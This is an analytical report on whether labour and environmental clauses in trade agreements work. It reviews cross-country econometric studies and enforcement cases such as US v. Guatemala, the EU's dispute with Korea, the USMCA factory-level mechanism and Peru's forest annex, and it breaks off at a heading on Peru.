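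Their instrument is the average share of a country's trade partners' agreements that contain labour clauses with dispute procedures. Suppose Peru has agreements with three countries, and such clauses appear in 20, 40 and 60 per cent of those countries' agreements, an average of 40 per cent. If the three include the clauses more often in their deals with others, the average rises. Peru's own labour record did not cause that rise, but Peru becomes more likely to face the same demand.

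The first stage of the calculation predicts the depth of each country's clauses from its partners' averages in the previous two years. The second tests whether countries with greater predicted depth have better rights, controlling for income, trade, the number of trade agreements, ratification of core ILO conventions, fixed differences between countries and changes common to all countries in a given year. The estimated effect of hard depth on rights in law rose from 0.409 in the simple comparison to 3.045.

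This works only if the partners' habits affect Peru's labour rights solely through Peru's agreements, which is open to doubt. Governments that favour labour clauses may also fund inspections or attach conditions to aid, and their importers may demand better conditions from suppliers. The average also covers only countries with which Peru already has agreements, so it depends partly on Peru's own choice of partners. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso tested whether their instruments gave conflicting answers and found that they did not. But all the instruments are versions of the same average from different years, so they could share a flaw.

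Another difficulty is that the study measures rights one year after a clause applies. If governments reform to win an agreement, as Kim found for US partners, some of the improvement comes too early to count. Postnikov and Bastiaens found that the EU's partners tended to improve after signing, which this design would capture better.

### Better laws, but no measurable change in practice

The outcomes are the two CIRIGHTS scores, each out of 14. Each number below shows how many points a country's score would change if its depth rose from 0 to 1, with the standard error in brackets.

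| | Rights in law | Rights in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Soft depth | 0.518 (2.632) | 0.561 (2.668) |
| Hard depth | 3.045 (1.058) | 0.663 (1.359) |

Only the effect of hard depth on rights in law is significant. No country's hard depth rose from 0 to 1, so a rise of one standard deviation, about 0.19, is a more realistic measure. A rise of that size is associated with a gain of 0.59 points in the legal score, or 0.29 standard deviations. A country might gain one point by amending a statute to meet every ILO standard on child labour instead of missing one or two.

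When Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso added high-income countries or switched to a later version of the union-rights index that Sari and colleagues had used, hard depth still improved the law and still did not significantly change practice. They also found no significant difference between upper-middle-income countries and poorer ones.

They conclude that enforceable clauses widen the gap between law and practice, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that laws improve. They estimate that the gap grows by 2.462 points per unit of hard depth, with a standard error of 1.471, which is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The estimates suggest that where the gap widened, laws improved while practice stayed much the same, so workers are not necessarily worse off than before.

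Other studies in their review fit this pattern. Siroën and Andrade found that agreements with labour clauses led governments to ratify more ILO conventions but did not significantly affect workers' rights. Dewan and Ronconi's study is a partial exception. They found that US agreements increased the number of labour inspectors and inspections in Latin America, though more inspections do not guarantee that employers obey the law.

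### Why "no significant effect" is not "no effect"

Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso write that signing an agreement with only soft clauses is not significantly different from signing one with no labour clauses. Their numbers do not prove that soft clauses have no effect.

Among countries that have only soft clauses, the average depth is 0.141. At that depth, the estimated gain in rights in law is 0.518 × 0.141, or 0.07 points. Multiplying the standard error by the same depth reduces it from 2.632 to 0.37. The 95 per cent interval, which is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.65 to +0.80 points.

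Hard clauses have an average depth of 0.397, so their estimated gain is 3.045 × 0.397, or 1.21 points, with an interval from about 0.39 to 2.03. The whole interval is above zero, so there is good evidence that hard clauses helped, at least if the instrument is sound. The interval for soft clauses includes both a gain and a loss of 0.59 points, which is the size of the headline gain for a one-standard-deviation rise in hard depth. The data are too imprecise to tell whether soft clauses help, harm or do nothing.

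The results also do not show that hard depth does more than the same amount of soft depth. The two coefficients differ by 2.53. The standard error of that difference depends on how the two estimates are correlated, but it is at least 1.57, the gap between their own standard errors (2.632 and 1.058). The difference is therefore at most 1.6 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. A typical hard agreement does seem to improve the law by about 1.1 points more than a typical soft one, but it is also nearly three times as deep.

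The study also can't rule out a considerable gain in rights in practice. At average hard depth, the interval runs from about −0.79 to +1.32 points, and the upper end is large relative to the average country's practice score of 4.6.

### What the studies count as a hard clause

Studies of "hard" or "enforceable" clauses don't all use those terms in the same way. Another study, *Deep Trade Agreements, Development Assistance and Sustainability Goals* (Francois, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025), examined labour, environmental and civil rights provisions in more than 120 countries.

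| Study | What counts as hard or enforceable | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|
| Hafner-Burton | Benefits depend on respect for human rights | Penalty possible, with or without a panel |
| Sari and colleagues | Arbitration on union rights, with possible sanctions | Sanctionable |
| Francois and colleagues | Precise wording, not excluded from dispute settlement | Arbitrable |
| Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso | At least one of 24 dispute-settlement items | Arbitrable at most, in many cases |

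The study in the last row provides the strongest evidence for enforceable clauses. It relies on the ILO's broad count of dispute mechanisms, so an EU agreement whose experts can only make recommendations appears to count as "hard". If so, both groups it compares include clauses without sanctions, and the study tests whether a dispute procedure helps rather than whether sanctions do.

Besides dispute settlement, the hard index measures obligations and cooperation, which make up two-thirds of it. For a country that already has a dispute procedure, six more cooperation items raise the index by 0.17, as much as twelve more dispute items. With either change, the predicted gain in law is about half a point. The improvement could therefore come partly from training programmes and joint committees. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso could not separate the parts because they nearly always occur together.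 Of the 98 agreements with labour obligations, 95 also provide for cooperation.

Better data are available, because the coding scheme that Sari and colleagues used records the type of dispute procedure separately from the remedies. Raess and Sari (2021), in *Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements (LABPTA)*, later published a version that covers 492 agreements.

### Does cooperation reach the workplace?

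In *Social Clauses in Free Trade Agreements*, Bazillier and Rana (2025) found that reported violations of ILO standards were lower where an agreement set up institutions for cooperation. Agreements between rich and poor countries accounted for this result. Legally enforceable clauses were associated with more ratifications of ILO conventions but no significant change in reported violations. The study used a difference-in-difference method, which compares how much countries changed after signing with how much others changed over the same period.

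A study of informal work, which falls outside labour law and social insurance, points to the same conclusion. *Labor Clauses in Preferential Trade Agreements*, by Bellakhal, Ben Kheder and Haffoudhi, examined 112 countries from 2000 to 2017. Trade agreements generally increased informality in low- and middle-income countries, with or without labour clauses. Informality fell where the labour clause relied on deep cooperation and the partner was a high-income country. That could matter for rights in practice, because informal workers benefit little from a better labour code.

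Two studies cast doubt on whether cooperation improves workers' rights. Sari and colleagues found no significant effect on practice, although their estimate pointed towards improvement. Francois and colleagues found no change in labour performance, whether or not the clauses were enforceable. They used a demanding test, comparing each signatory with a mix of non-signatories weighted to match its earlier trend in labour performance. However, within the enforceable group, they did not separate agreements with strong cooperation from those without it.

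Bazillier and Rana's finding and Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso's conflict less than they appear to. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso's soft category excludes every country with a dispute procedure in any of its agreements, which leaves out much of the most serious cooperation. The highest depth score is 0.34 in the soft category and 0.72 in the hard category. Cooperation could work when a committee meets and a partner provides funding, yet show no effect among countries whose agreements contain little more than a promise to exchange information.

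Studies also measure outcomes with different indexes, so two careful studies can reach different conclusions about the same countries. A country that cut the number of ILO standards it fails to enforce on a subject from six to three would still score 0 in practice on CIRIGHTS, while a count of violations would show progress. Sari and colleagues found that an older index of this kind matched their own fairly well on which countries had good rights, but that changes in the older index were almost uncorrelated with changes in their legal scores.

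Less encouragingly, governments willing to host joint committees may already have been planning to improve workers' rights. Bazillier and Rana try to allow for this, but they draw on the same idea about partners' agreements as Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, so the two studies share its weaknesses.

A lack of money may explain part of the remaining gap between law and practice. Francois and colleagues found that countries with enforceable labour commitments received less EU aid. They had expected a result like this, because a donor may see less need to help once the law is in place, or may rely on dispute procedures instead. Passing a labour law costs a government little, but inspectors need funding every year, and the countries with the firmest commitments seem to have had less help paying to meet them.

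## What happened when governments tried to enforce labour clauses?

Cross-country studies mostly cover labour clauses that no government has ever invoked. Enforcement attempts are few enough to examine one by one. Complaints between governments have led to many consultations, one arbitration that the complainant lost, and one expert report that carried no penalty. Workers have gained more from a newer procedure between the United States and Mexico, which targets individual factories.

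### NAFTA's labour side agreement

The side agreement applied from 1994 to 2020. A union could complain to the labour ministry of another member country. That ministry could hold hearings and recommend talks between labour ministers.

How far a complaint could go depended on its subject. Complaints about the right to organise, bargain or strike could go no further than the ministers. Complaints about discrimination or forced labour could go on to a committee of outside experts, but only those about workplace safety, child labour or minimum wages could reach a panel. The clause on union rights was therefore binding but not arbitrable, while the clauses on safety, child labour and minimum wages were sanctionable.

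Unions and other groups filed about 40 complaints over those 26 years, and none went beyond the ministerial stage. Many concerned union rights in Mexico, and the agreement provided no further step for complaints about union rights. Other complaints could have gone further, but no government pursued them. For example, in 2000, workers at two Mexican car-parts plants complained of chemical exposure and injuries from repetitive work. The US office recommended consultations, and the two labour ministries set up a working group on safety.

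Brookings' *Assessing the USMCA Rapid Response Labor Mechanism in Mexico* (2026) calls the side agreement non-enforceable. That is accurate for union rights, but the agreement did allow sanctions on the subjects that could reach a panel, and governments chose not to pursue them. Moore and Scherrer's *Conditional or Promotional Trade Agreements* reports that many studies blame this lack of political will for the agreement's limited results.

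### United States v. Guatemala

The 2004 agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic had the usual US labour clause of its time. A panel could rule only on failures to enforce domestic labour law that were "sustained or recurring" and occurred "in a manner affecting trade". Breaches could be penalised, but *Labour Standards Provisions in EU Free Trade Agreements* (Harrison, Barbu and colleagues, 2018) points out that the agreement capped the penalty at $15 million, a limit it did not place on commercial breaches. The money would have gone into a fund for improving labour enforcement in the offending country.

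In April 2008 the AFL-CIO and six Guatemalan workers' organisations complained to the US Department of Labor. The United States requested consultations in 2010 and a panel in 2011, then put the case on hold while the two governments negotiated and tried an 18-point enforcement plan. It revived the case in September 2014, and the panel ruled in June 2017, more than nine years after the complaint.

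The United States proved part of its case against Guatemala. Guatemalan courts had ordered employers to reinstate and compensate unlawfully dismissed workers, but the authorities had not enforced the orders. The panel found such failures at eight worksites, affecting 74 workers.

The panel then ruled out nearly all of these failures because the United States had not shown that they occurred "in a manner affecting trade". It held that a failure affects trade only if it gives some competitive advantage to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. The United States had to show such an advantage at each employer, for instance because unlawful dismissals had frightened other workers out of organising, but did not have to show that prices or export volumes had changed. It succeeded for only one company, a clothing maker called Avandia.

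The remaining issue was whether the failures were "sustained or recurring". Failures at eight worksites might have been a recurring course of conduct, but the panel counted only those that affected trade. That left a single company's case, which was not enough. The United States therefore lost, and the agreement allowed no appeal.

Labour advocates objected that an exporter that escapes a court order has plainly saved money, so a complainant should not have to prove an advantage factory by factory. The panel's defenders could answer that the governments had chosen to include a trade condition, which had to exclude some cases. The negotiators of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, largely sided with the critics. They reversed the burden of proof and defined a failure as affecting trade if it involves a person or industry that produces traded goods. An exporter's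 unlawful dismissals would normally meet that definition.

The ruling required nothing of Guatemala. Pressure continued through a separate complaint at the ILO, which workers' delegates had filed in 2012 over murders, threats and dismissals of trade unionists. According to Infobae's *La queja laboral que Guatemala enfrentó durante 14 años ante la OIT* (2026), the ILO ended one stage of the case in 2018, reopened it in 2023 and closed it on 16 November 2026. Guatemala avoided a commission of inquiry, the ILO's most serious form of investigation, but must report every year until 2029. Its labour minister said an inquiry could have had commercial repercussions because the United States and the EU follow the country's labour record. Access to foreign markets therefore still gave Guatemala a reason to cooperate, even though the one attempt to use the trade agreement had failed.

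### The EU's case against Korea

The EU's 2011 agreement with South Korea had no sanctions. In 2017, Moore and Scherrer cited it as an example of a procedure that leads only to more dialogue. The EU requested consultations in December 2018 and a panel of experts in July 2019. The panel reported in January 2021.

Korea argued that the labour commitments covered only matters related to trade. The panel disagreed, because the promise to respect the ILO's fundamental principles did not include the trade condition that the United States had failed to meet in its case against Guatemala. The EU could therefore challenge Korea's union law without proving that the law gave any exporter an advantage.

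The panel found three faults in that law. The law excluded some self-employed people from its definition of a worker, denied legal status to unions that admitted people outside the definition, and required unions to choose their officers from their members. The EU lost its complaint about how Korea certified new unions.

The EU also lost on ratification, the issue that had attracted the most attention. Korea had promised "continued and sustained efforts" to ratify the ILO's fundamental conventions, but after seven years it had not ratified four of the eight. The panel found that the promise was legally binding but that Korea's recent efforts satisfied it.

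Korea's parliament then approved three of the missing conventions in February 2021, although the panel had not required it to. These covered forced labour, freedom of association and collective bargaining, and took effect in April 2022. Parliament left out Convention 105, which forbids forced labour as a punishment for political views or for striking. Korean law, including the National Security Act, allowed courts to sentence people to prison with compulsory labour for some political offences.

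Domestic politics explains much of this. Moon Jae-in promised during the 2017 presidential campaign to ratify the conventions, more than a year before the EU opened the dispute. His party won a large parliamentary majority in April 2020, and parliament amended the union law that December, a month before the panel reported. Under the two previous presidents, both conservatives, the same clause had produced no new ratifications.

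The dispute may still have helped. It ran throughout the period when Moon's government was trying to pass the reforms, and gave the government an argument to use against employers and the opposition. But the panel's report cannot have caused the December 2020 amendments. At most, a procedure without sanctions seems to have sped up a reform that the government already wanted.

### How the Rapid Response Mechanism works

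Through its Facility-Specific Rapid Response Labor Mechanism (RRM), the USMCA also lets a government act against one workplace without first proving that another government has failed nationwide. Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026) explains that some members of Congress wanted this because they doubted that disputes between governments would be enough to secure compliance. The RRM covers freedom of association and collective bargaining at workplaces that export or compete with traded goods in certain sectors, but excludes agriculture.

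A case from November 2026 shows the procedure. On 30 September a Mexican union complained to the US government about MadoBox, a company in Michoacán that makes boxes for avocado exporters. The Rio Times' *Mexican Box Maker Blames Layoffs on Avocados* (2026) reports that the union accused MadoBox of arranging a union contract without involving the workers and firing people for union activity. The company denies this and says it cut jobs because avocado exports fell.

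The case proceeds as follows:

1. A committee led by the US Trade Representative (USTR) and the Department of Labor has 30 days to decide whether there is enough credible evidence. It decided that there was.
2. On 2 November the United States asked Mexico to review the case. It also suspended "liquidation", the final customs accounting, for goods from the plant. The goods can still enter the country, but importers cannot be sure what duty they will finally owe.
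3. Mexico has ten days to accept the review and 45 days from the request to finish it, which means by 17 December.
4. If Mexico finds a denial of rights, the two governments have ten days of consultations to agree on a remedy, such as reinstatement, back pay or a new union vote.
5. If they cannot agree, the United States can ask for a panel of labour experts. Should the panel find a denial of rights, the United States can withdraw tariff benefits from the factory's goods or impose other penalties. USTR's *Chapter 31 Annex A; Facility-Specific Rapid-Response Labor Mechanism* adds that it can refuse entry to goods from repeat offenders.

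The RRM is therefore sanctionable, and it puts commercial pressure on the employer before any panel rules. It also applies very unequally. ICPA's *Labor* (2026), an industry association's guide, explains that Mexico can bring a case against an American workplace only if that workplace is already under an enforced order of the US labour relations board. Every case so far has involved a workplace in Mexico.

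### What the factory cases have achieved

MadoBox was the fifty-second case. By 12 November 2026 Mexico's labour ministry had finished 49 investigations, found no sign of a violation in 14 of them, and closed 33 cases, according to La Capital's *STPS defiende avances del T-MEC y rechaza interpretación de casos* (2026).

The ministry published those figures in response to El Economista's *Concluye plan de reparación en 4 de 52 casos del T-MEC* (2026), which reported that the ministry had announced completed remediation plans in only four cases. The ministry objected that many cases end in other ways, for example with a memorandum of understanding. The newspaper's count also omits plans that the United States has announced as complete. For example, the US Department of Labor's *Labor Rights USMCA Cases* lists successful remediation at a Goodyear tyre plant in February 2024.

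Cases have become more common and slower, as El Economista's *Mecanismo Laboral del T-MEC triplica sus tiempos y acumula récord histórico* (2026) shows.

| Year filed | Cases | Days to close |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | 62 and 133 |
| 2022 | 3 | 6 to 87 |
| 2023 | 13 | 35 to 371 |
| 2024 | 11 | Up to 580 |
| 2025 | 14 | Up to 353 |
| 2026, to 23 September | 5 | All still open |

The figures for recent years will rise because the slowest cases have not ended yet. One case from 2024 has already exceeded the maximum in the table. The United States requested a review of the Akwel car-parts plant in Ciudad Juárez on 22 November 2024, and Mexico found a denial of rights 45 days later. The two governments closed the case on 28 September 2026, 675 days after the request. The mechanism's short deadlines apply to the investigation, and remedying a violation can take much longer.

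Panels are even slower and have decided only three cases. ICPA reports that one panel found it had no jurisdiction over the San Martín mine. A second found a denial of rights at the Atento call centre in August 2025, and a third found a severe denial at the Camino Rojo mine in March 2026, after an on-site inspection. The United States requested panels on the manufacturers Pirelli and Bader in December 2024, and both cases were still pending in September 2026.

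Individual workers can benefit substantially. At Alimentos Grole, a company in Sonora, the remedy reinstated nine people with full back pay, gave severance to two, and abolished an internal committee that the company had set up to rival the union. At the General Motors plant in Silao, 6,500 employees got a democratic vote on their union contract. They later formed an independent union, which negotiated an 8.5 per cent pay rise.

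A company may also agree to a remedy after Mexico has cleared it. In January 2026 the ministry concluded that the tyre maker Corporación de Occidente had not denied its workers their rights. After talks between the two governments, the company still accepted a plan to offer 12 dismissed workers their jobs back or compensation. Supporters of the mechanism can see this as correcting a weak investigation. An employer might reply that it had to settle, whatever the facts, to get its customs accounts cleared.

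Brookings counted 32 cases concluded by August 2025. Eleven of them led to a new union or a new or revised collective agreement. USTR estimated that 42,000 workers had benefited by January 2025, which is less than 1 per cent of Mexico's more than 5 million manufacturing workers. In the car industry, eight agreements covering 21,348 workers raised pay by an average of 8.5 per cent, while inflation was 5.5 per cent.

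The American Economic Liberties Project, an advocacy group, reached a similar verdict. Its *First Comprehensive Review of USMCA Labor Cases Shows Tool Delivered Wins* examined 37 cases brought up to June 2025 and found that nearly two-thirds of those concluded led to workers fired for union activity being reinstated. But Benjamin Davis of the United Steelworkers, an American union, said the mechanism "has not actually changed the reality". According to Brookings, employer-friendly unions still represent workers at most unionised workplaces.

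Neither evaluation compares these factories with similar ones that faced no complaint, so they can't show how much would have changed without one. Mexico rewrote its labour law in 2019, partly under pressure from the USMCA negotiations, giving workers a secret vote on union contracts and creating new labour courts. The mechanism depends on those reforms, because a foreign complaint achieves little unless workers can hold a valid vote. Counting cases may also understate the benefit, since employers who fear a complaint may behave better. Brookings cites a 3M factory in San Luis Potosí where an independent union organised successfully without a complaint.

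Achieving results like these also costs more than leaving a clause unused. Bown and Claussen (2024), in *The Rapid Response Labor Mechanism of the US–Mexico–Canada Agreement*, describe the considerable money and staff that both governments put into running it. Brookings reports that Mexico cut funding for labour enforcement in 2025, and that the US administration cut support for organisations that help workers use the mechanism.

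### After the 2026 review

The USMCA required its members to review it after six years. On 1 July 2026, Mexico and Canada backed a 16-year extension, but the United States refused to renew the agreement in its current form (The Rio Times, *US Auto Union Presses Mexico on Low Wages*, 2026). The agreement remains in force with yearly reviews and expires on 1 July 2036 unless all three governments extend it.

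The mechanism's rules have not changed, and the United States opened four new cases between 25 September and 2 November. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, expects the harder labour questions to remain unresolved into 2027 and possibly to require action by Congress. In late November the United States and Mexico were still negotiating, according to The Rio Times' *Mexico Says 90 US Trade Disputes Are Settled* (2026).

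Unions want a stronger mechanism. A joint statement published as Trade Justice Network's *Canadian and Mexican unions call for improved labour rights protections* (2026) says the mechanism has contributed to dozens of victories but complains of flawed investigations and slow panels. The unions want it to cover agriculture, child labour, forced labour, discrimination and safety, and to apply fully to workplaces in the United States and Canada. Mexico's government has asked the United States for more evidence and wants the mechanism to be a last resort.

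### The EU accepts sanctions

In 2018 the European Commission decided to improve its procedure for labour and environmental disputes without adding penalties. It reversed that position in June 2022, after years of criticism from unions and the European Parliament. Future agreements would allow sanctions as a last resort for serious breaches of the ILO's fundamental principles and rights at work or the Paris Agreement on climate change.

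The agreement with New Zealand, signed in July 2023 and in force since May 2024, was the first to apply the new policy. Labour disputes, like most others under the chapter, now go through the agreement's general dispute procedure. If a panel finds a breach, the losing side must comply, but for most labour and environmental duties the other side can only keep monitoring. If the breach concerns a core commitment and continues, the winning side can suspend concessions.

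Neither side appears to have used the procedure so far. New Zealand is a wealthy country with long-established labour institutions, so it was unlikely to be the first defendant, and the lack of cases is little evidence of whether sanctions deter violations.

Mazzetti (2026), in *The Evolving Legal Architecture of EU Social Clauses*, sees a gradual move towards firmer enforcement in recent EU texts, but the change is uneven. The interim trade agreement with Chile, in force since February 2025, still provides for expert panels but not sanctions.

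### The case against sanctions

Opponents of sanctions worry that rich countries will use them to protect their own industries. Developing countries made this argument when they kept labour standards out of the WTO in the 1990s, and opponents can now cite recent US practice to support it. The US Department of Labor says the factory cases put American workers and businesses first. When USTR opened a case against a Yokohama tyre plant in Mexico in September 2026, it linked the decision to the closure of the company's plant in Virginia and the loss of nearly 600 American jobs. The United States itself has not ratified many of the ILO's core conventions.

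A complaint with a protectionist motive can still be true. Mexican workers' organisations filed many of the petitions, including the one against Yokohama. In Vanguardia's *Aumentan peticiones sindicales a EU por abusos laborales* (2026), the Mexican union leader Víctor Manuel Mendoza Pantoja says that the Mexican government finds the mechanism invasive but that it has worked for his federation. Independent panels offer some protection against weak cases, as the San Martín decision shows, but less when customs pressure starts immediately and a panel takes years. Letting Mexico bring complaints about American workplaces on equal terms would answer the charge of protectionism better than any assurance about motives.

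Sanctions may also hurt the workers they are meant to help. A tariff on a country's clothing exports eliminates jobs in factories that obeyed the law as well as those that broke it. Penalties on a single factory avoid most of that harm, but that factory's workers can still be hurt. At VU Manufacturas in Piedras Negras, workers organised an independent union and went through two RRM cases, and the company then closed the plant. The company had been facing bankruptcy before the first petition, so the mechanism may not have caused the closure, but it could not save the jobs.

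A fine spent on labour inspection in the offending country, as in the agreement with Guatemala, would harm workers less than trade sanctions would. But a government might rather pay a small fine than confront powerful employers. Supporters of sanctions argue that a credible threat seldom has to be carried out, and most cases under the USMCA's Rapid Response Mechanism (RRM) have ended before a panel ruled. Before 2020, however, governments almost never pressed labour complaints far enough to make the threat credible.

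A third objection is that countries will refuse to sign. An agreement with a weak labour clause might do more good than one with a strong clause that never enters into force, especially if it includes money for inspectors. WTO members' failure to agree on labour standards supports this view. However, the Central American countries, Mexico and New Zealand all accepted labour clauses backed by sanctions. They judged that the trade benefits were worth the risk, but a country with less to gain, or more to fear from a complaint, might decide otherwise.

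## How have environmental clauses performed?

On average, deforestation speeds up after a trade agreement takes effect, and clauses that protect forests seem to prevent most of that increase. This is stronger evidence of practical effects than researchers have found for clauses on workers' rights. Results for emissions and other pollution are mixed, and none of the main studies shows that an environmental clause needs penalties to work.

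### Satellite and customs data

Scores for labour rights in practice depend on written reports, so a country's score can fall because conditions get worse or because diplomats or journalists look harder. Satellite estimates of forest loss avoid that problem because researchers apply the same method to images of every country. A government also can't improve its figures by passing a law or keeping inspectors out.

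Customs data have a similar advantage. Traders must declare what they ship, and the importing country keeps its own record of the same goods, so researchers can compare the two without having to judge how well a government is behaving. But customs data only show what traders declare, so illegally cut timber with forged papers is recorded as legal.

### Forest clauses and forest loss

*The Effectiveness of Environmental Provisions in Regional Trade Agreements* (Abman, Lundberg and Ruta, 2021) compares forest loss under agreements with and without forest clauses, defined as any that require members to prevent deforestation, trade sustainably in forest products or protect biodiversity. For each agreement that took effect between 2004 and 2014, the paper adds up the members' yearly forest loss, using satellite estimates from 2001 to 2014.

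In a simple comparison across all the agreements, forest clauses were associated with about 7 per cent more forest loss. This is a selection effect, because governments negotiate forest clauses where forests are in danger and leave them out where there is little forest to lose.

To correct for it, Abman and colleagues estimated how likely each agreement was to contain a forest clause, given its members' forest cover, biodiversity, region and earlier agreements. They then matched each agreement that had a clause with one that was about as likely to have one but did not. This left 35 agreements with forest clauses and 10 without. Several of those 10 were matched with more than one agreement.

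In the matched agreements without forest clauses, yearly forest loss rose by about 23 per cent after the agreement took effect. Forest clauses offset nearly all of that rise. A group of countries that had been losing 1,000 square kilometres of forest a year would lose about 1,230 after an agreement without a clause and about 1,000 after an agreement with one. The clauses therefore kept forest loss close to its earlier level but did not reduce it below that level. The journal version, Abman and colleagues (2024), also concludes that the clauses "almost entirely" offset the increase.

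Abman and colleagues estimate that the clauses saved about 7,500 square kilometres of forest between 2003 and 2014, roughly 1 per cent of the world's average net forest loss over a period of that length.

Most of the effect seems to come from farming. The harvested area grew by about 6 per cent after agreements without forest clauses and did not measurably grow after agreements with them. Farm output still appeared to rise after both kinds of agreement, which suggests that farmers got more from land they had already cleared. The effect was strongest in tropical developing countries. Abman and colleagues found no significant effect on timber production or exports.

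The small comparison group is a weakness. The agreement between South Korea and ASEAN served as a match several times, and some ASEAN members already had rapid deforestation. When Abman and colleagues excluded this agreement, the estimated benefit was 24 per cent, so it did not drive the result. A separate analysis of all countries, not just those in matched agreements, gave similar results. The evidence was weaker when they measured forest loss as a share of forest cover.

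These checks leave some doubts unresolved. The satellite data treat any vegetation taller than five metres as forest, so felling a timber plantation looks the same as clearing ancient rainforest. Adding up members' losses accounts for deforestation that moves between members of an agreement, but not for deforestation that moves to countries outside it. Matching only works on characteristics that researchers can observe. A government that already planned to crack down on land clearing might be more willing to accept a forest clause, and would lose less forest with or without it.

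### Exports, emissions and regulations

In *Do environmental provisions in trade agreements make exports from developing countries greener?*, Brandi, Schwab and colleagues (2020) found that agreements with environmental clauses reduced developing countries' "dirty" exports, those from heavily polluting industries, and increased their exports of environmental goods by about 17 per cent. They found a larger effect in countries with strict environmental regulations, so the clauses may work partly by reinforcing national law. Cleaner exports do not necessarily mean less pollution, however, because a steel mill that exports less may sell more at home.

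The effect of environmental clauses on greenhouse gas emissions seems to depend on what the clauses cover. *Do PTAs with Environmental Provisions Reduce GHG Emissions?* (Sorgho and Tharakan, 2022) studied 165 countries from 1995 to 2012. It distinguished agreements with climate clauses from those whose environmental clauses covered other subjects, and found that agreements with climate clauses reduced emissions.

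Environmental clauses also seem to change national law. *Taking climate change seriously in the design of trade agreements* cites earlier work by Brandi and others, which found that the clauses promoted domestic reforms, particularly in developing countries. More recently, in *Greening Regional Trade Agreements and Domestic Regulation*, Carfora, Scoppola and Montagnani (2026) counted the technical regulations on pesticides and fertilisers that 142 countries reported to the WTO between 1995 and 2017. Each additional agreement with a clause on these chemicals was associated with about 2.5 more regulations.

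That estimate fell to between 0.4 and 1.1 in models that controlled for the number of regulations a country had in the previous year. Clauses on organic food had no positive effect in any model. The count also gives equal weight to a trivial labelling rule and a ban on a dangerous pesticide, and does not measure whether farmers use fewer chemicals. Some of the regulations may be protectionist. Carfora and colleagues note that governments can use technical rules to shield domestic producers once tariffs have come down.

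### Does it matter whether a clause is enforceable?

Abman and colleagues tested whether forest clauses worked better in agreements that had a special procedure for environmental disputes as well as a general one. They found no further reduction in forest loss and concluded that enforceable wording and a general dispute procedure are enough.

Abman and colleagues treat every agreement in their sample as having a general procedure that covers the whole agreement, so the test does not show that such a procedure is necessary. Their description may also not fit every agreement. Their examples of agreements with forest or biodiversity clauses include the EU's agreement with South Korea, under which environmental disputes can lead only to an expert report. Clauses without sanctions may therefore have contributed to the good results.

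Francois and colleagues compared enforceable environmental clauses, meaning those subject to arbitration, with non-enforceable ones. They found no significant improvement from enforceable clauses on any of 12 environmental indicators. In agreements without the EU, however, several indicators got significantly worse after countries accepted non-enforceable clauses, and fewer did after countries accepted enforceable ones. They suggest that enforceability may help offset the environmental damage from economic growth.

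The estimates themselves give less support to that idea. The table shows changes relative to the average, in agreements without the EU. Asterisks mark results significant at the 10 per cent level or better.

| Indicator | Non-enforceable clauses | Enforceable clauses |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions relative to GDP (higher is worse) | +37%* | −0.2% |
| CO2 emissions relative to exports (higher is worse) | +52%* | +47% |
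| Ozone exposure index (lower is worse) | −9%* | −7% |
| Nitrogen management index (lower is worse) | −6%* | −4% |
| Protected areas index (lower is worse) | −7%* | −9% |

In four of the five rows, the estimates for the two kinds of clause are close, but those for enforceable clauses are too uncertain to be statistically significant. Only emissions relative to GDP show a large difference, and different groups of countries accepted the two kinds of clause.

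Chance could also explain several of the significant results. Francois and colleagues ran 48 environmental tests, including those for EU agreements. If the clauses had no effect, about five tests would still reach the 10 per cent significance level by chance, and eight did. One of the eight showed a nearly 5 per cent improvement in fine-particle pollution after EU agreements with unenforceable clauses.

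Francois and colleagues also found no significant change in forest area, but they tested environmental clauses in general, most of which do not mention forests. And because a country's total forest area changes slowly, it is a poor measure of changes in the speed of clearing. These differences could explain the apparent conflict with the satellite study.

The Economic Research Forum (2024), a research network focused on the Middle East, views enforceability more favourably. It reports that environmental clauses are more effective when they are legally enforceable and open to dispute settlement. However, it judged the clauses by their effect on trade, and more trade in green products, though welcome, is not a direct measure of environmental damage.

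Bastiaens and Postnikov compared the American and European models and found that they differed mainly in timing. Countries that signed with the United States tended to improve their environmental policies during the negotiations, while the EU's partners tended to improve theirs after the agreement took effect, which suggests that both models can change policy.

The EU's newer agreements may eventually allow a clearer comparison, because they enforce similar promises differently. Its agreement with New Zealand allows sanctions for serious breaches of climate commitments. Its deal with India relies on dialogue and consultation for climate and environmental disputes, according to Eco-Business' *Climate enforcement weak in India-EU ‘mother of all deals’, experts say*.

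### Peru's forest annex

The trade agreement between the United States and Peru, in force since 2009, has an unusually specific annex on logging. Peru already had a body, OSINFOR, to supervise timber harvesting. According to the British think tank ODI, it was meant to be independent under the forest law of 2000, but the government had placed it under the national forest authority. Peru also had export quotas for mahogany, but poor checks on the number of standing trees had weakened them.

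The annex, part of the agreement's *Chapter Eighteen Environment*, gave Peru 18 months to carry out a long list of reforms. Among other things, Peru had to:

- hire more enforcement staff and adopt an anti-corruption plan for forest officials
- increase the criminal penalties for illegal logging
- make OSINFOR "an independent and separate agency"
- survey its protected tree species and set a yearly export quota for bigleaf mahogany
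- inspect an area on the ground before approving any harvest of protected trees there

An outsider can check compliance with most of these duties without much argument. None of them requires proof of an effect on trade, though the same chapter's general duty to enforce environmental law does. The United States lost its labour case against Guatemala because it could not prove such an effect.

The annex also gives the United States ways to check individual companies. Peru must audit its timber exporters at least every five years. The United States can request an extra audit of a particular company or ask Peru to verify that a particular shipment was legal. Peru must then visit the exporter or producer, and US officials can ask to come along. The United States can hold the shipment while it waits, and USTR's United States–Peru fact sheet adds that customs officers can refuse entry to certain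 shipments under verification.

The annex can therefore lead to sanctions in two ways. The United States can take Peru to a panel under the agreement's general dispute procedure, after consultations, or act against a company's timber without a panel. Only Peru's exporters face these checks, which makes the annex similar to the factory mechanism that the United States later negotiated with Mexico.

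### What changed in Peru

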